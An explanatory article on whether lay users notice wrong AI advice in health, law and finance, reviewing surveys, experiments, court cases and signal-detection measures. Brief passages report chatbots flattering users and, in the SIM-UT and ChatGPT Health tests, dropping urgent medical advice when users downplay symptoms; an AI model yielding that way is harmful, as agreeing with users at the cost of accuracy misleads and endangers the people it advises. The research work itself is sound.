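# Whether lay users can notice when an AI advisor is wrong

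## What does it mean to notice that an AI advisor is wrong?

People now ask AI systems about symptoms, legal disputes and money, and some of the answers are wrong. A lay user is a person who asks for advice in a field in which they have no professional training. An AI advisor is an AI system, usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, that answers questions about what is true or what to do. Researchers in medicine, law and finance have tried to measure how often lay users notice bad advice, and their results depend heavily on what they count as noticing.

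In March 2026, the supermarket Aldi dismissed a worker in Australia, who filed an AI-generated claim that evening with the Fair Work Commission, the tribunal for unfair dismissals. A worker needs six months in the job to bring such a claim. According to HCAMag's *Worker must pay ALDI's costs after running dismissal claim on AI*, the count stops on the day the employer gives notice, not on the day the dismissal takes effect. He was three days short, but his AI-generated filings relied on the later date. Michael Easton, the deputy president handling the case, wrote to him that the claim was hopeless and that he might have to pay Aldi's costs. He replied with more AI-generated text based on the same date and gave up only at the hearing. The claim cost him 1,230 Australian dollars, according to Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026).

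Both dates were real, and the worker knew both. The mistake was in a legal premise about which date counts, and nothing in the wording of the AI text could have shown him that. HCAMag's *Worker who used AI in 'hopeless' claim ordered to pay* reports Easton's view that comparing the arguments with the Commission's website and letters would have shown the worker that they were "just plain wrong". Easton thought it "quite possible" that the worker had submitted the AI output blindly, but the worker may have had doubts and submitted it anyway.

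### How many people ask

About half of American adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). Health is the best-measured of the three fields. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Of these, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a March poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32% had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026).

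The best figure for how many people ask chatbots about legal problems comes from Britain. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it, according to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24. *A survey of lay people's willingness to generate legal advice* (Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024) had found that few people had used a language model in place of a lawyer, though willingness was growing.

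In a survey of 4,000 Americans by the analytics company JD Power, 40% had used AI in the previous three months to help manage their finances, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* The largest group of these users were people JD Power calls "overextended", who may be over budget and carrying some debt, and who can presumably least afford a bad answer.

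These percentages can't be used to rank the fields, because the legal figure covers only people with a recent dispute, the financial figure includes questions as minor as which cereal to buy, and the Pew health figure has no time limit. The percentages do show that asking an AI advisor is ordinary in all three fields.

### Doubting, judging, verifying and acting

"Noticing" can mean any of four things. A user may doubt an answer, feeling that it could be wrong. They may judge that the particular answer is wrong. They may verify it against a source other than the AI advisor. Or they may not act on it. Each of these can happen without the others.

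Doubt about AI advice is common and easy to express. In an earlier KFF poll, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them. Healthcare Dive reported a Pew survey in which only 18% rated health chatbots extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them very convenient. Gallup found that about a third of recent users of AI for health trust the information, yet 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary, so skipping them was not necessarily a mistake. Still, some people are acting on advice from a source that people as a group rate rather poorly.

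General doubt about chatbots gives a user little help in judging any single answer. David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio whom Michigan Public interviewed, knows that chatbots flatter their users and tells ChatGPT to stop when it praises all his ideas. He also asked it whether to put a pay rise towards his debts or his retirement account, and he followed its advice. There is no sign that the advice was bad. But he is wary of a flattering tone, and a wrong answer in a sober tone would not make him suspicious.

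It is hard to observe whether people verify a chatbot's advice. In the JUSTICE survey, only 6% of chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone, and the average chatbot user drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. That is encouraging, but a person can ask a chatbot, a relative and a helpline about the same eviction without comparing their answers. In some of the conversations that participants shared, users instead asked the chatbot to check a human adviser's work, such as whether their solicitor had done a proper job. In the most extreme case, the Aldi worker carried on even after an official had done the verification for him and sent him the result.

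Researchers measure different steps depending on what they ask participants to do. Trust ratings measure doubt, marking each answer as correct or incorrect measures judgement, clicks on outside sources measure verification, and a final decision measures action. Two experiments with opposite main findings can therefore both be right. Researchers also test whether people can tell AI text from human text, which is a separate skill because knowing who or what wrote an answer does not show whether it is true.

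### What a lay user could see

Anyone can notice some kinds of error. If an AI advisor gives 31 June as the last day for an appeal, the user does not need to know the law to see the mistake, because it is common knowledge that June has 30 days. An answer can also contradict itself, for example by stating a notice period of four weeks near the top and counting out two weeks at the end. The user can catch this without outside knowledge by reading carefully enough to compare the two passages.

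An invented source, such as a court case that never took place, looks just like a real one on the page. The user has to look it up outside the conversation, which is usually quick and gives a clear answer, but people evidently skip this step. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, reports that his tracker of suspected and confirmed AI fabrications in UK cases reached 100 in October 2026. The total includes only fakes that somebody caught or suspected, so it doesn't measure how often people miss them.

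False specialist claims are much harder to notice, because the user needs the knowledge they were asking the AI for. The Aldi date is one example. Another is a dispute at Lanmar, an Australian firm whose directors used AI to try to remove a colleague. ChatGPT treated a question about a company director as a matter of employment law, and the New South Wales Supreme Court eventually ordered the directors to sell the firm (So, *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, 2026). When an answer starts in the wrong branch of law, each sentence can still be accurate, and then checking them one at a time won't reveal the error.

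When an AI advisor's error is an omission, there is no false sentence for the user to notice. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about his diet, took sodium bromide for three months, and arrived in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, a poisoning that doctors now rarely see. He had been trying to cut out all salt and used the bromide in its place, according to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. A reply that names bromide as a substitute for chloride may be true of cleaning products, but a dieter also needs a warning not to eat it, and someone who has never heard of the danger will not notice that the warning is missing.

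Advice that suits most people can still be wrong for the person who asked. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told an AI model that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. Its answer, worded very confidently, was to form an S corporation, a type of company with some tax advantages. As she added more facts, the recommendation changed to an LLC, a different type of company. She told Michigan Public that without her background knowledge she would have come away with the wrong information. In this kind of error, the user already knows the fact that would change the answer but has no reason to think it is worth mentioning.

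The same participants will probably seem better at noticing errors when an experimenter plants impossible dates in the AI's advice than when the experimenter leaves information out.

### Judging an expert from outside

This difficulty existed before AI. Economists distinguish goods that a buyer can inspect before purchase from goods whose quality the buyer learns by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even in normal use and can establish only by paying for more information. One example is removing an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so never learns whether the operation was needed.

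Some advice is more of a credence good than other advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a wilting tomato plant will know within a week or two whether the answer was right. Someone who asks how to split savings between debt and a pension may wait thirty years, and even then won't see how the other choice would have turned out. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor measure of accuracy. Kikuchi and colleagues found that among Pew respondents who used chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% not too or not at all helpful. Those figures would be much the same if a fair share of the answers had been wrong in ways the users never discovered. Darby and Karni were mainly concerned with fraud, since a mechanic who diagnoses a fault also sells the repair. A chatbot often doesn't sell what it recommends, which weakens the motive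 to deceive, but its user is no better able to judge the advice than the mechanic's customer.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman put the matter as a question about knowledge. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice cannot follow the technical reasons of either. He thought the novice had five kinds of evidence available:

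- the arguments the experts give, including how well each meets the other's objections
- how many other experts agree
- what qualified third parties think of them, credentials included
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman was cautiously hopeful that novices can judge experts, especially by their track records, because some claims that only specialists can assess at first can later be checked by anyone. A novice who cannot check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day.

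These ways of judging an expert work less well when the advisor is an AI. A lay user can watch how smoothly a chatbot handles objections, but chatbots answer smoothly whether or not they are right. A second chatbot may agree only because its developers trained it on much the same text, and Goldman warned that agreement among experts is weak evidence when they are not independent. To judge a track record, users need to find out whether past advice was right, which they can't do when the advice is a credence good, meaning one whose quality they can't judge even after using it.

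Goldman's question also differs from the lay user's. He asked whom to trust, while the user of a mostly reliable AI advisor has to work out which of its answers are wrong. An excellent track record does not help with that and, if anything, makes the user less careful.

Still, the novice is not helpless, as the Aldi case illustrates. The worker's two advisors, a chatbot and the official who would decide the claim, disagreed. The official had the credentials and no stake in the result. All of Goldman's indirect tests supported trusting the official, and applying them required no knowledge of employment law.

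### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

To measure whether people notice an error, a researcher first needs a ground truth, which is the answer the study counts as correct and the basis for counting it as correct. For the Aldi claim, the basis is a legal rule. In medicine, it is often the judgment of a panel of doctors, who may disagree with each other.

Judged against a ground truth, a user can make two kinds of error: overreliance, which is accepting or acting on wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Underreliance has its own drawbacks. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to win a claim against the energy company SSE over a defunct electricity meter. If he had dismissed whatever a chatbot told him about the law, he would have lost that help.

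Users can make two kinds of mistakes, missing wrong advice and flagging correct advice, and two rates measure these separately. The hit rate is the share of wrong advice that users flag as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct advice that they flag. Suppose an AI advisor gives three users 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

| User | Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | Correct answers flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Right verdicts (of 100) |
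|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | none shown | 80 |
| Rejects half at random | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Weighs each answer | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | about 1.5 | 84 |

The user who accepts all 100 answers is right 80 times and catches none of the 20 errors. The user who weighs each answer is right 84 times, so their accuracy is similar even though the second user catches 12 errors. The hit rate alone is also misleading. The random rejecter catches 10 errors, nearly as many as the careful user, but also rejects half of the good advice. Of the 50 answers the random rejecter keeps, one in five is wrong, the same rate as in the original 100, compared with one in ten of the 80 that the careful user keeps.

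Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates into a measure of how well a user tells wrong advice from right, whatever their general level of suspicion. It comes from signal detection theory, which engineers worked out for radar and psychologists later adopted. The idea is that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion, that wrong answers arouse more of it on average, and that the user flags whatever passes a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both sorts of answer, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

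d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. For the careful user, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.53. The random rejecter's two rates are equal, so d′ is 0. The formula is undefined for the user who accepts everything, because z(0) is minus infinity, but this user treats all answers alike and so has shown no ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

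A user's threshold can change while d′ stays the same. Suppose the careful user becomes warier and now flags 17 of the 20 wrong answers and 25 of the 80 correct ones. The hit rate rises from 60% to 85%, but d′ is still about 1.5. The user catches five more wrong answers but also rejects 17 more correct ones, and is no better at telling the two apart. If a study reports hit rates without false-alarm rates, readers cannot distinguish this change from a real gain in skill.

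The balance between catching errors and rejecting correct answers also shifts as AI advisors improve. Suppose only 10 of the 100 answers are wrong, and the careful user still rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. They now catch 6 errors, miss 4, and reject 9 correct answers, so 87 of their verdicts are right. Accepting everything would have given 90 right verdicts, so the careful user does worse by checking if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. But if acting on a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the careful user suffers 49 units of harm, compared with 100 for the user who accepts everything.

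## Do lay users notice wrong health advice?

Two studies of health advice from chatbots seem to contradict each other. In one, people accepted 87% of the AI answers that doctors had marked down. In the other, people flagged more than half of the wrong advice they saw and only about one in seven pieces of correct advice. Much of the gap is probably because some errors were far more obvious than others. Some of it probably comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as wrong.

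### Answers that doctors had marked down

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply, and put them to GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. Newer models had long superseded GPT-3 by the time the journal NEJM AI published the study in 2025.

Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, marking it Yes, Maybe or No. An answer counted as high accuracy if no physician marked it No and at most two marked it Maybe. It counted as low accuracy if most marked it Maybe or No, and 44% of the answers fell into this group. Three Maybes and a Yes were enough, so a "low-accuracy" answer could be one that some physicians doubted but none judged inaccurate.

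The physicians also knew that they were grading AI, which seems to have affected their ratings. In a side study, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers below doctors' answers for accuracy, while physicians who did not know the source rated the two about the same. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low group partly because the physicians knew AI wrote them.

About 100 members of the public took part in each of three experiments. Each person read ten questions, each with one answer that the researchers picked at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

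In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did about as well as chance, guessing correctly for 50% of doctors' answers, 53% of high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of low-accuracy ones. They rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5, whether they had guessed right or wrong. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) found that 392 Americans could tell ChatGPT's replies from a clinician's about 65% of the time. Those participants knew that exactly five of the ten replies came from a chatbot, and they earned a bonus for correct guesses. Nov, Singh and Mann did not assess whether the replies were accurate.

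In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written the answers, and they judged the content.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

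If "not valid" counts as a flag, participants flagged 13% of the AI answers that doctors had rated low in accuracy and 5% of those rated high. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, only slightly better than chance. Participants flagged the doctors' own answers more often than either, at 19%. Differences in how willing participants were to follow the advice, and in how much they wanted to look for more information, were small enough to be due to chance.

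One of the printed examples suggests why people found so little to object to. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor said no, and explained that the usual treatment is a tube to drain the air from around a collapsed lung. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That answer sounds modest and sensible, so someone who reads only GPT-3's reply has no reason to suspect that it suggests the wrong operation.

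In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers and had no clear effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. People may have sensed weaknesses in the low-accuracy answers, but this result is only slight evidence that they did.

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of its own project, describes the low-accuracy advice as potentially harmful. But the physicians graded accuracy, completeness and strength, not harm. The experiments support the narrower claim that lay readers barely distinguished answers that satisfied doctors from answers that did not.

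### Five wrong replies out of fifteen

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found people much more alert. In August 2025 they showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. For each of five complaints, two of the chatbot's replies were correct and one was wrong. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed that the advice was accurate.

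If any disagreement counts as a flag, the published figures give an average hit rate of 57.9% and an average false-alarm rate of 13.6%, for a d′ of about 1.3. On average, 23% of people thought the wrong advice was accurate and 19% were neutral, so not everyone who failed to flag it believed it. Counting neutral answers as flags too would raise the hit rate to 77% and the false-alarm rate to 25%, but d′ would rise only to about 1.4.

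These averages hide a wide spread.

| Complaint | Wrong advice flagged | Wrong advice judged accurate | Correct advice flagged (average of two) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1.9 |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 17.4% | 23.5% | 1.3 |
| Rash | 58.3% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 1.4 |
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 27.0% | 7.8% | 1.2 |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 0.9 |

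Whether people notice false reassurance seems to depend more on how the reply is worded than on the complaint itself. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people detect it more easily when a complaint is widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain or fever in a child, than when it is heartburn or a rash, but their own figures show the opposite for chest pain and heartburn. The wrong heartburn reply told the user to ignore the problem and added that "Heartburn is never dangerous", a claim people can doubt without medical training. The wrong headache reply began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration" and suggested rest and water, which is ordinary advice and would be right for many headaches. More than a third of participants judged that reply accurate.

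Participants flagged wrong advice about fever 71% of the time, almost as often as for heartburn, but they also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct advice about fever. They seem to have been warier of anything a chatbot said about a sick child. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) was about the same as for chest pain, where they flagged far fewer wrong replies. The d′ values are rough because there was only one wrong reply per complaint, so small differences between them mean little.

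Participants' willingness to follow the advice matched their judgement of it fairly closely. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness averaged 5.1 for correct replies and 3.1 for wrong ones. For the wrong replies on chest pain and headache, it was about 3.7, close to the midpoint.

Hedging made little difference to how confident the chatbot seemed. Whether or not they hedged, all ten correct replies scored between 4.8 and 5.8 out of 7 for sounding confident, and all five wrong ones scored between 3.9 and 4.3. People may have rated a reply as confident because they believed it, whereas the usual worry is that they believe a reply because it sounds confident.

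Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. The share who would do so ranged from 50% to 89% across the seven replies with a disclaimer, and varied about as widely across the replies without one. The disclaimers differed in wording, so the comparison is a weak test of any particular warning.

Participants' self-rated health literacy had no significant link with trust. Only six of the 115 people rated themselves below "somewhat confident" in understanding health information, which limits what this result can show. The analysis also tested only whether people with higher literacy trusted the chatbot more or less overall, not whether they were better at telling its right replies from its wrong ones.

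The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They decided themselves which replies were wrong, and no clinician checked their labels. They did not randomise the order of the scenarios, so participants may have grown sharper or more tired along the way. They did not ask about education or occupation, so some participants may have had medical training. Participants also reported what they would do about an imaginary symptom, which may differ from what they would do about a real one.

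### Why the two results differ

The studies differed most in their errors. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI system to write inaccurate advice on purpose, and some of it was crude. The errors in the GPT-3 answers arose without anyone asking for them. It was also less clear which GPT-3 answers were wrong. When three of four doctors answer "Maybe", a lay reader who accepts the answer has not clearly made a mistake, so the 87% acceptance rate overstates how much wrong advice people accepted.

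The questions differed as well. Readers with mild doubts can register them on a seven-point scale, but not in a forced choice between valid and not valid. Participants in the European survey also read three replies to the same complaint and could go back to change their ratings. One of the chest pain replies warned of a possible heart attack and told the user to call emergency services, so participants could see that a more relaxed reply conflicted with it without knowing any medicine. Even so, only 42% flagged the wrong advice on chest pain. A person at home usually gets a single reply and has nothing to compare it with.

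In a much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults who regularly used AI each saw one chatbot answer, with no other to compare it to. The answer was either right or wrong and was about medicine, gardening or physics. The medical answer was about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct version gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong version gave 500 mg. The wording was otherwise almost the same, and both versions ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional.

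Across the three topics, participants rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. This gap is 0.16 standard deviations, compared with about 1.3 for d′, a similar measure, in the European survey. People rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on the other topics. Nov and colleagues had similarly found that average trust fell from 3.9 out of 5 for tasks such as scheduling to 2.9 for diagnosis and treatment. But among participants who saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly by topic.

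Participants did appear to care about accuracy. Once Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were right, trust in the right and wrong ones moved almost two standard deviations apart. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, reported in the same paper, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of chatbot answers. The experiment gives little support for that confidence, at least when the error is a number that only a pharmacist or a patient on the drug would know. However, its participants looked at a screenshot with nothing at stake, and someone about to take the tablets might check more carefully.

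At a realistic error rate, a user with the better hit rate would still miss many wrong answers. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a 2026 study in which physicians judged 76% of answers to 212 everyday health prompts accurate, all from models that are now old. If 24 of 100 such answers are wrong, a user with the average rates from the European survey, where errors were often easy to see, would flag 14 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones. Of the 76 unflagged answers, 10 would be wrong, so the share of wrong answers would fall from 24% to about 13%. If a better model got only 5 answers in 100 wrong, the same user would flag 3 of those 5 and about 13 correct answers.

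### Talking to a chatbot instead of reading its answers

In real use, people describe their own symptoms and can ask follow-up questions, which might help them find errors or might create new ones. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Each read about a medical problem as if it were their own, then decided what care they needed and which conditions might explain it. Some talked to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites.

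Models given the full case descriptions named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time. People who talked to the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care.

The transcripts show that users' own judgement added very little when they sorted good suggestions from bad. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the physicians' list of relevant conditions. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were on the list, compared with about 34% if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. The same users who accepted bad suggestions also dropped good ones, so they both overrelied and underrelied on the models. The models mentioned at least one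 relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their answers.

Part of the problem began with the user's first message, which left out information the model needed in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models were also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One received the correct advice to get emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Each user saw only one reply, so neither could notice the inconsistency by comparing them.

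A few users did steer the conversation away from a mistake, and one apparently withheld a piece of information to test the model's suggestions against it later. Bean and colleagues collected these conversations in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models should make fewer errors, but it is less clear that they will help users spot the errors that remain.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that users often ignore incorrect recommendations. They asked 600 people in Germany without professional medical training to read a real patient's account of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Participants then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. Among those who had first chosen correctly and then received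 wrong advice, 22 of the 36 advised by ChatGPT (61%) and 21 of the 29 advised by Ada (72%) kept their correct choice.

People can ignore wrong advice without noticing that it is wrong. In the ChatGPT group, 83% of people kept their first choice, and many would presumably have done so whatever they read. Of the 36 people who started out right and received wrong advice, 14 gave up their correct decision. The figure for people who started out wrong and received correct advice from ChatGPT is hard to use, because the paper gives the share who switched as 57%, but the counts beside it, 38 of 52, come to 73%. Overall accuracy rose from 53% to 65% among people who read Ada's advice and stayed at about 54% among those who read ChatGPT's.

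ChatGPT's advice mostly moved people towards more urgent care. Participants recognised 16% of the self-care cases before reading the advice and 8% afterwards. Much of the wrong advice that people followed was probably over-cautious, and the usual harm from such advice is an unnecessary appointment.

Interviews with another 24 people suggest that users compare the advice with their own experience and readily accept it if the two agree. When the advice contradicted what they had thought, several interviewees became confused and decided to see a doctor soon. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt, but it relies on the user's first impression being good. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that lay people choose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of cases without help, compared with 58% to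 70% for language models. Users are therefore checking the advice against a judgement that is, on average, somewhat worse than the advice. If they wrongly think a symptom is minor, a wrongly reassuring answer will match what they already believe.

### False reassurance and missing warnings

False reassurance matters because many people ask a chatbot when they are deciding whether to get help. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said that making this decision was a major reason. Some people also use a chatbot as a second opinion. *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (Alzghaibi, 2026) reports a survey of 475 people in online patient groups in Saudi Arabia, in which 55% agreed that they used a chatbot to verify health information they had seen online.

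In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians found several chatbot answers that could have falsely reassured patients. One chatbot described heartburn symptoms as probably benign without knowing anything about the patient. Another answered a question about sciatica in pregnancy without mentioning that back pain can be a sign of preterm labour. Everything in the sciatica answer could be true, but because it gives an explanation that fits the pain, the reader has no reason to look for another cause.

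Omissions are hard to identify, even for graders looking for them. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), when a clinician and an AI grader both judged an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. A researcher measuring how often patients notice omissions would first have to define what a complete answer contains.

None of the experiments with lay users tested omissions on their own. Written comments in Denecke and Gabarron's survey suggest that people may notice one kind of gap, since participants complained that the chatbot had not asked enough about the patient's situation. This evidence is weak because two language models sorted the comments and no human checked the result. Noticing that an advisor asked no questions is also easier than knowing which question it should have asked.

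Tests of chatbots show how often users might face such errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, would have waited a day or two for an assessment if they had followed its advice. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the test's format accounts for part of such failure rates, so the 52% may not apply to ordinary conversations.

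Later results for other models are better but uneven. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) compared 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement over time. The best model chose the right level of care in 74% of assessments.

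Users can also prompt false reassurance themselves. In the ChatGPT Health test, recommendations in borderline cases were far more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case included family or friends playing down the symptoms. *SIM-UT* (2026) found the same weakness with simulated users who insisted that the bleeding was tiny or had basically stopped. They gave no new medical information, yet the chatbot dropped its urgent advice in the next turn. A real user would probably find that reply helpful, because it agrees with them, and would have no reason to report a fault. In the version for Kenya, the chatbot at first kept its urgent advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers revised it, versions built on ChatGPT and on Google's MedGemma kept that advice in all of them.

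## Do lay users notice wrong legal advice?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by putting errors into some pieces of legal advice, leaving the rest correct, and counting how many of each lay readers reject. Law therefore has no hit rate or false-alarm rate to compare with the figures for health. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how willing people are to act on a chatbot's legal advice, and from court rulings about people who acted on such advice and were caught.

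### Advice from ChatGPT or from a lawyer

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 adults in the UK. The researchers prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts to a Reddit forum. GPT-4o, then a current ChatGPT model, answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the questions in their own specialism. In the first two experiments, every participant read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated whether they would feel confident acting on the advice, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

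| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, but only by a quarter to half a point. The two ratings hardly differed when people knew the source. Participants who knew an answer came from a language model were no less willing to act on it than those who didn't.

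In the third experiment, another 110 people rated who they thought wrote each answer, from 1 (definitely a language model) to 6 (definitely a lawyer). Given one answer of each kind, the average participant would have rated the lawyer's answer as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.3, which here measures how well people recognise an author, not how well they notice an error. People in the first two experiments may have had a faint sense of which answers came from ChatGPT, but if so, it didn't put them off.

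ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words against 170) but harder to read. They averaged 72 on Lix, a readability score that rises with longer sentences and longer words, while the lawyers' answers averaged 57. A score of 50 counts as difficult and 60 as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this. Three of ChatGPT's 18 answers also began with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which may have raised ChatGPT's ratings when the source was hidden. The researchers removed these phrases only for the third experiment.

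The experiments cannot show whether anyone noticed wrong advice, because the researchers neither varied nor checked the accuracy of the answers. If ChatGPT's answers were as good as the lawyers', preferring them did no harm.

The printed examples suggest that some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. In one, a council had refused a homeowner permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council and cited two Acts of Parliament. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height rules, and that those rules don't restrict colour or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build. Participants saw only one of the two answers, so they couldn't notice that the two disagreed.

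Another questioner's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 deals with breaches of local traffic orders. A reader without legal training could have caught this mistake by searching for the name of the law.

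### Invented cases in court

Court records show how often people skip that sort of search when the stakes are real. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of rulings that deal with AI-invented material, usually citations of nonexistent cases. He includes rulings in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

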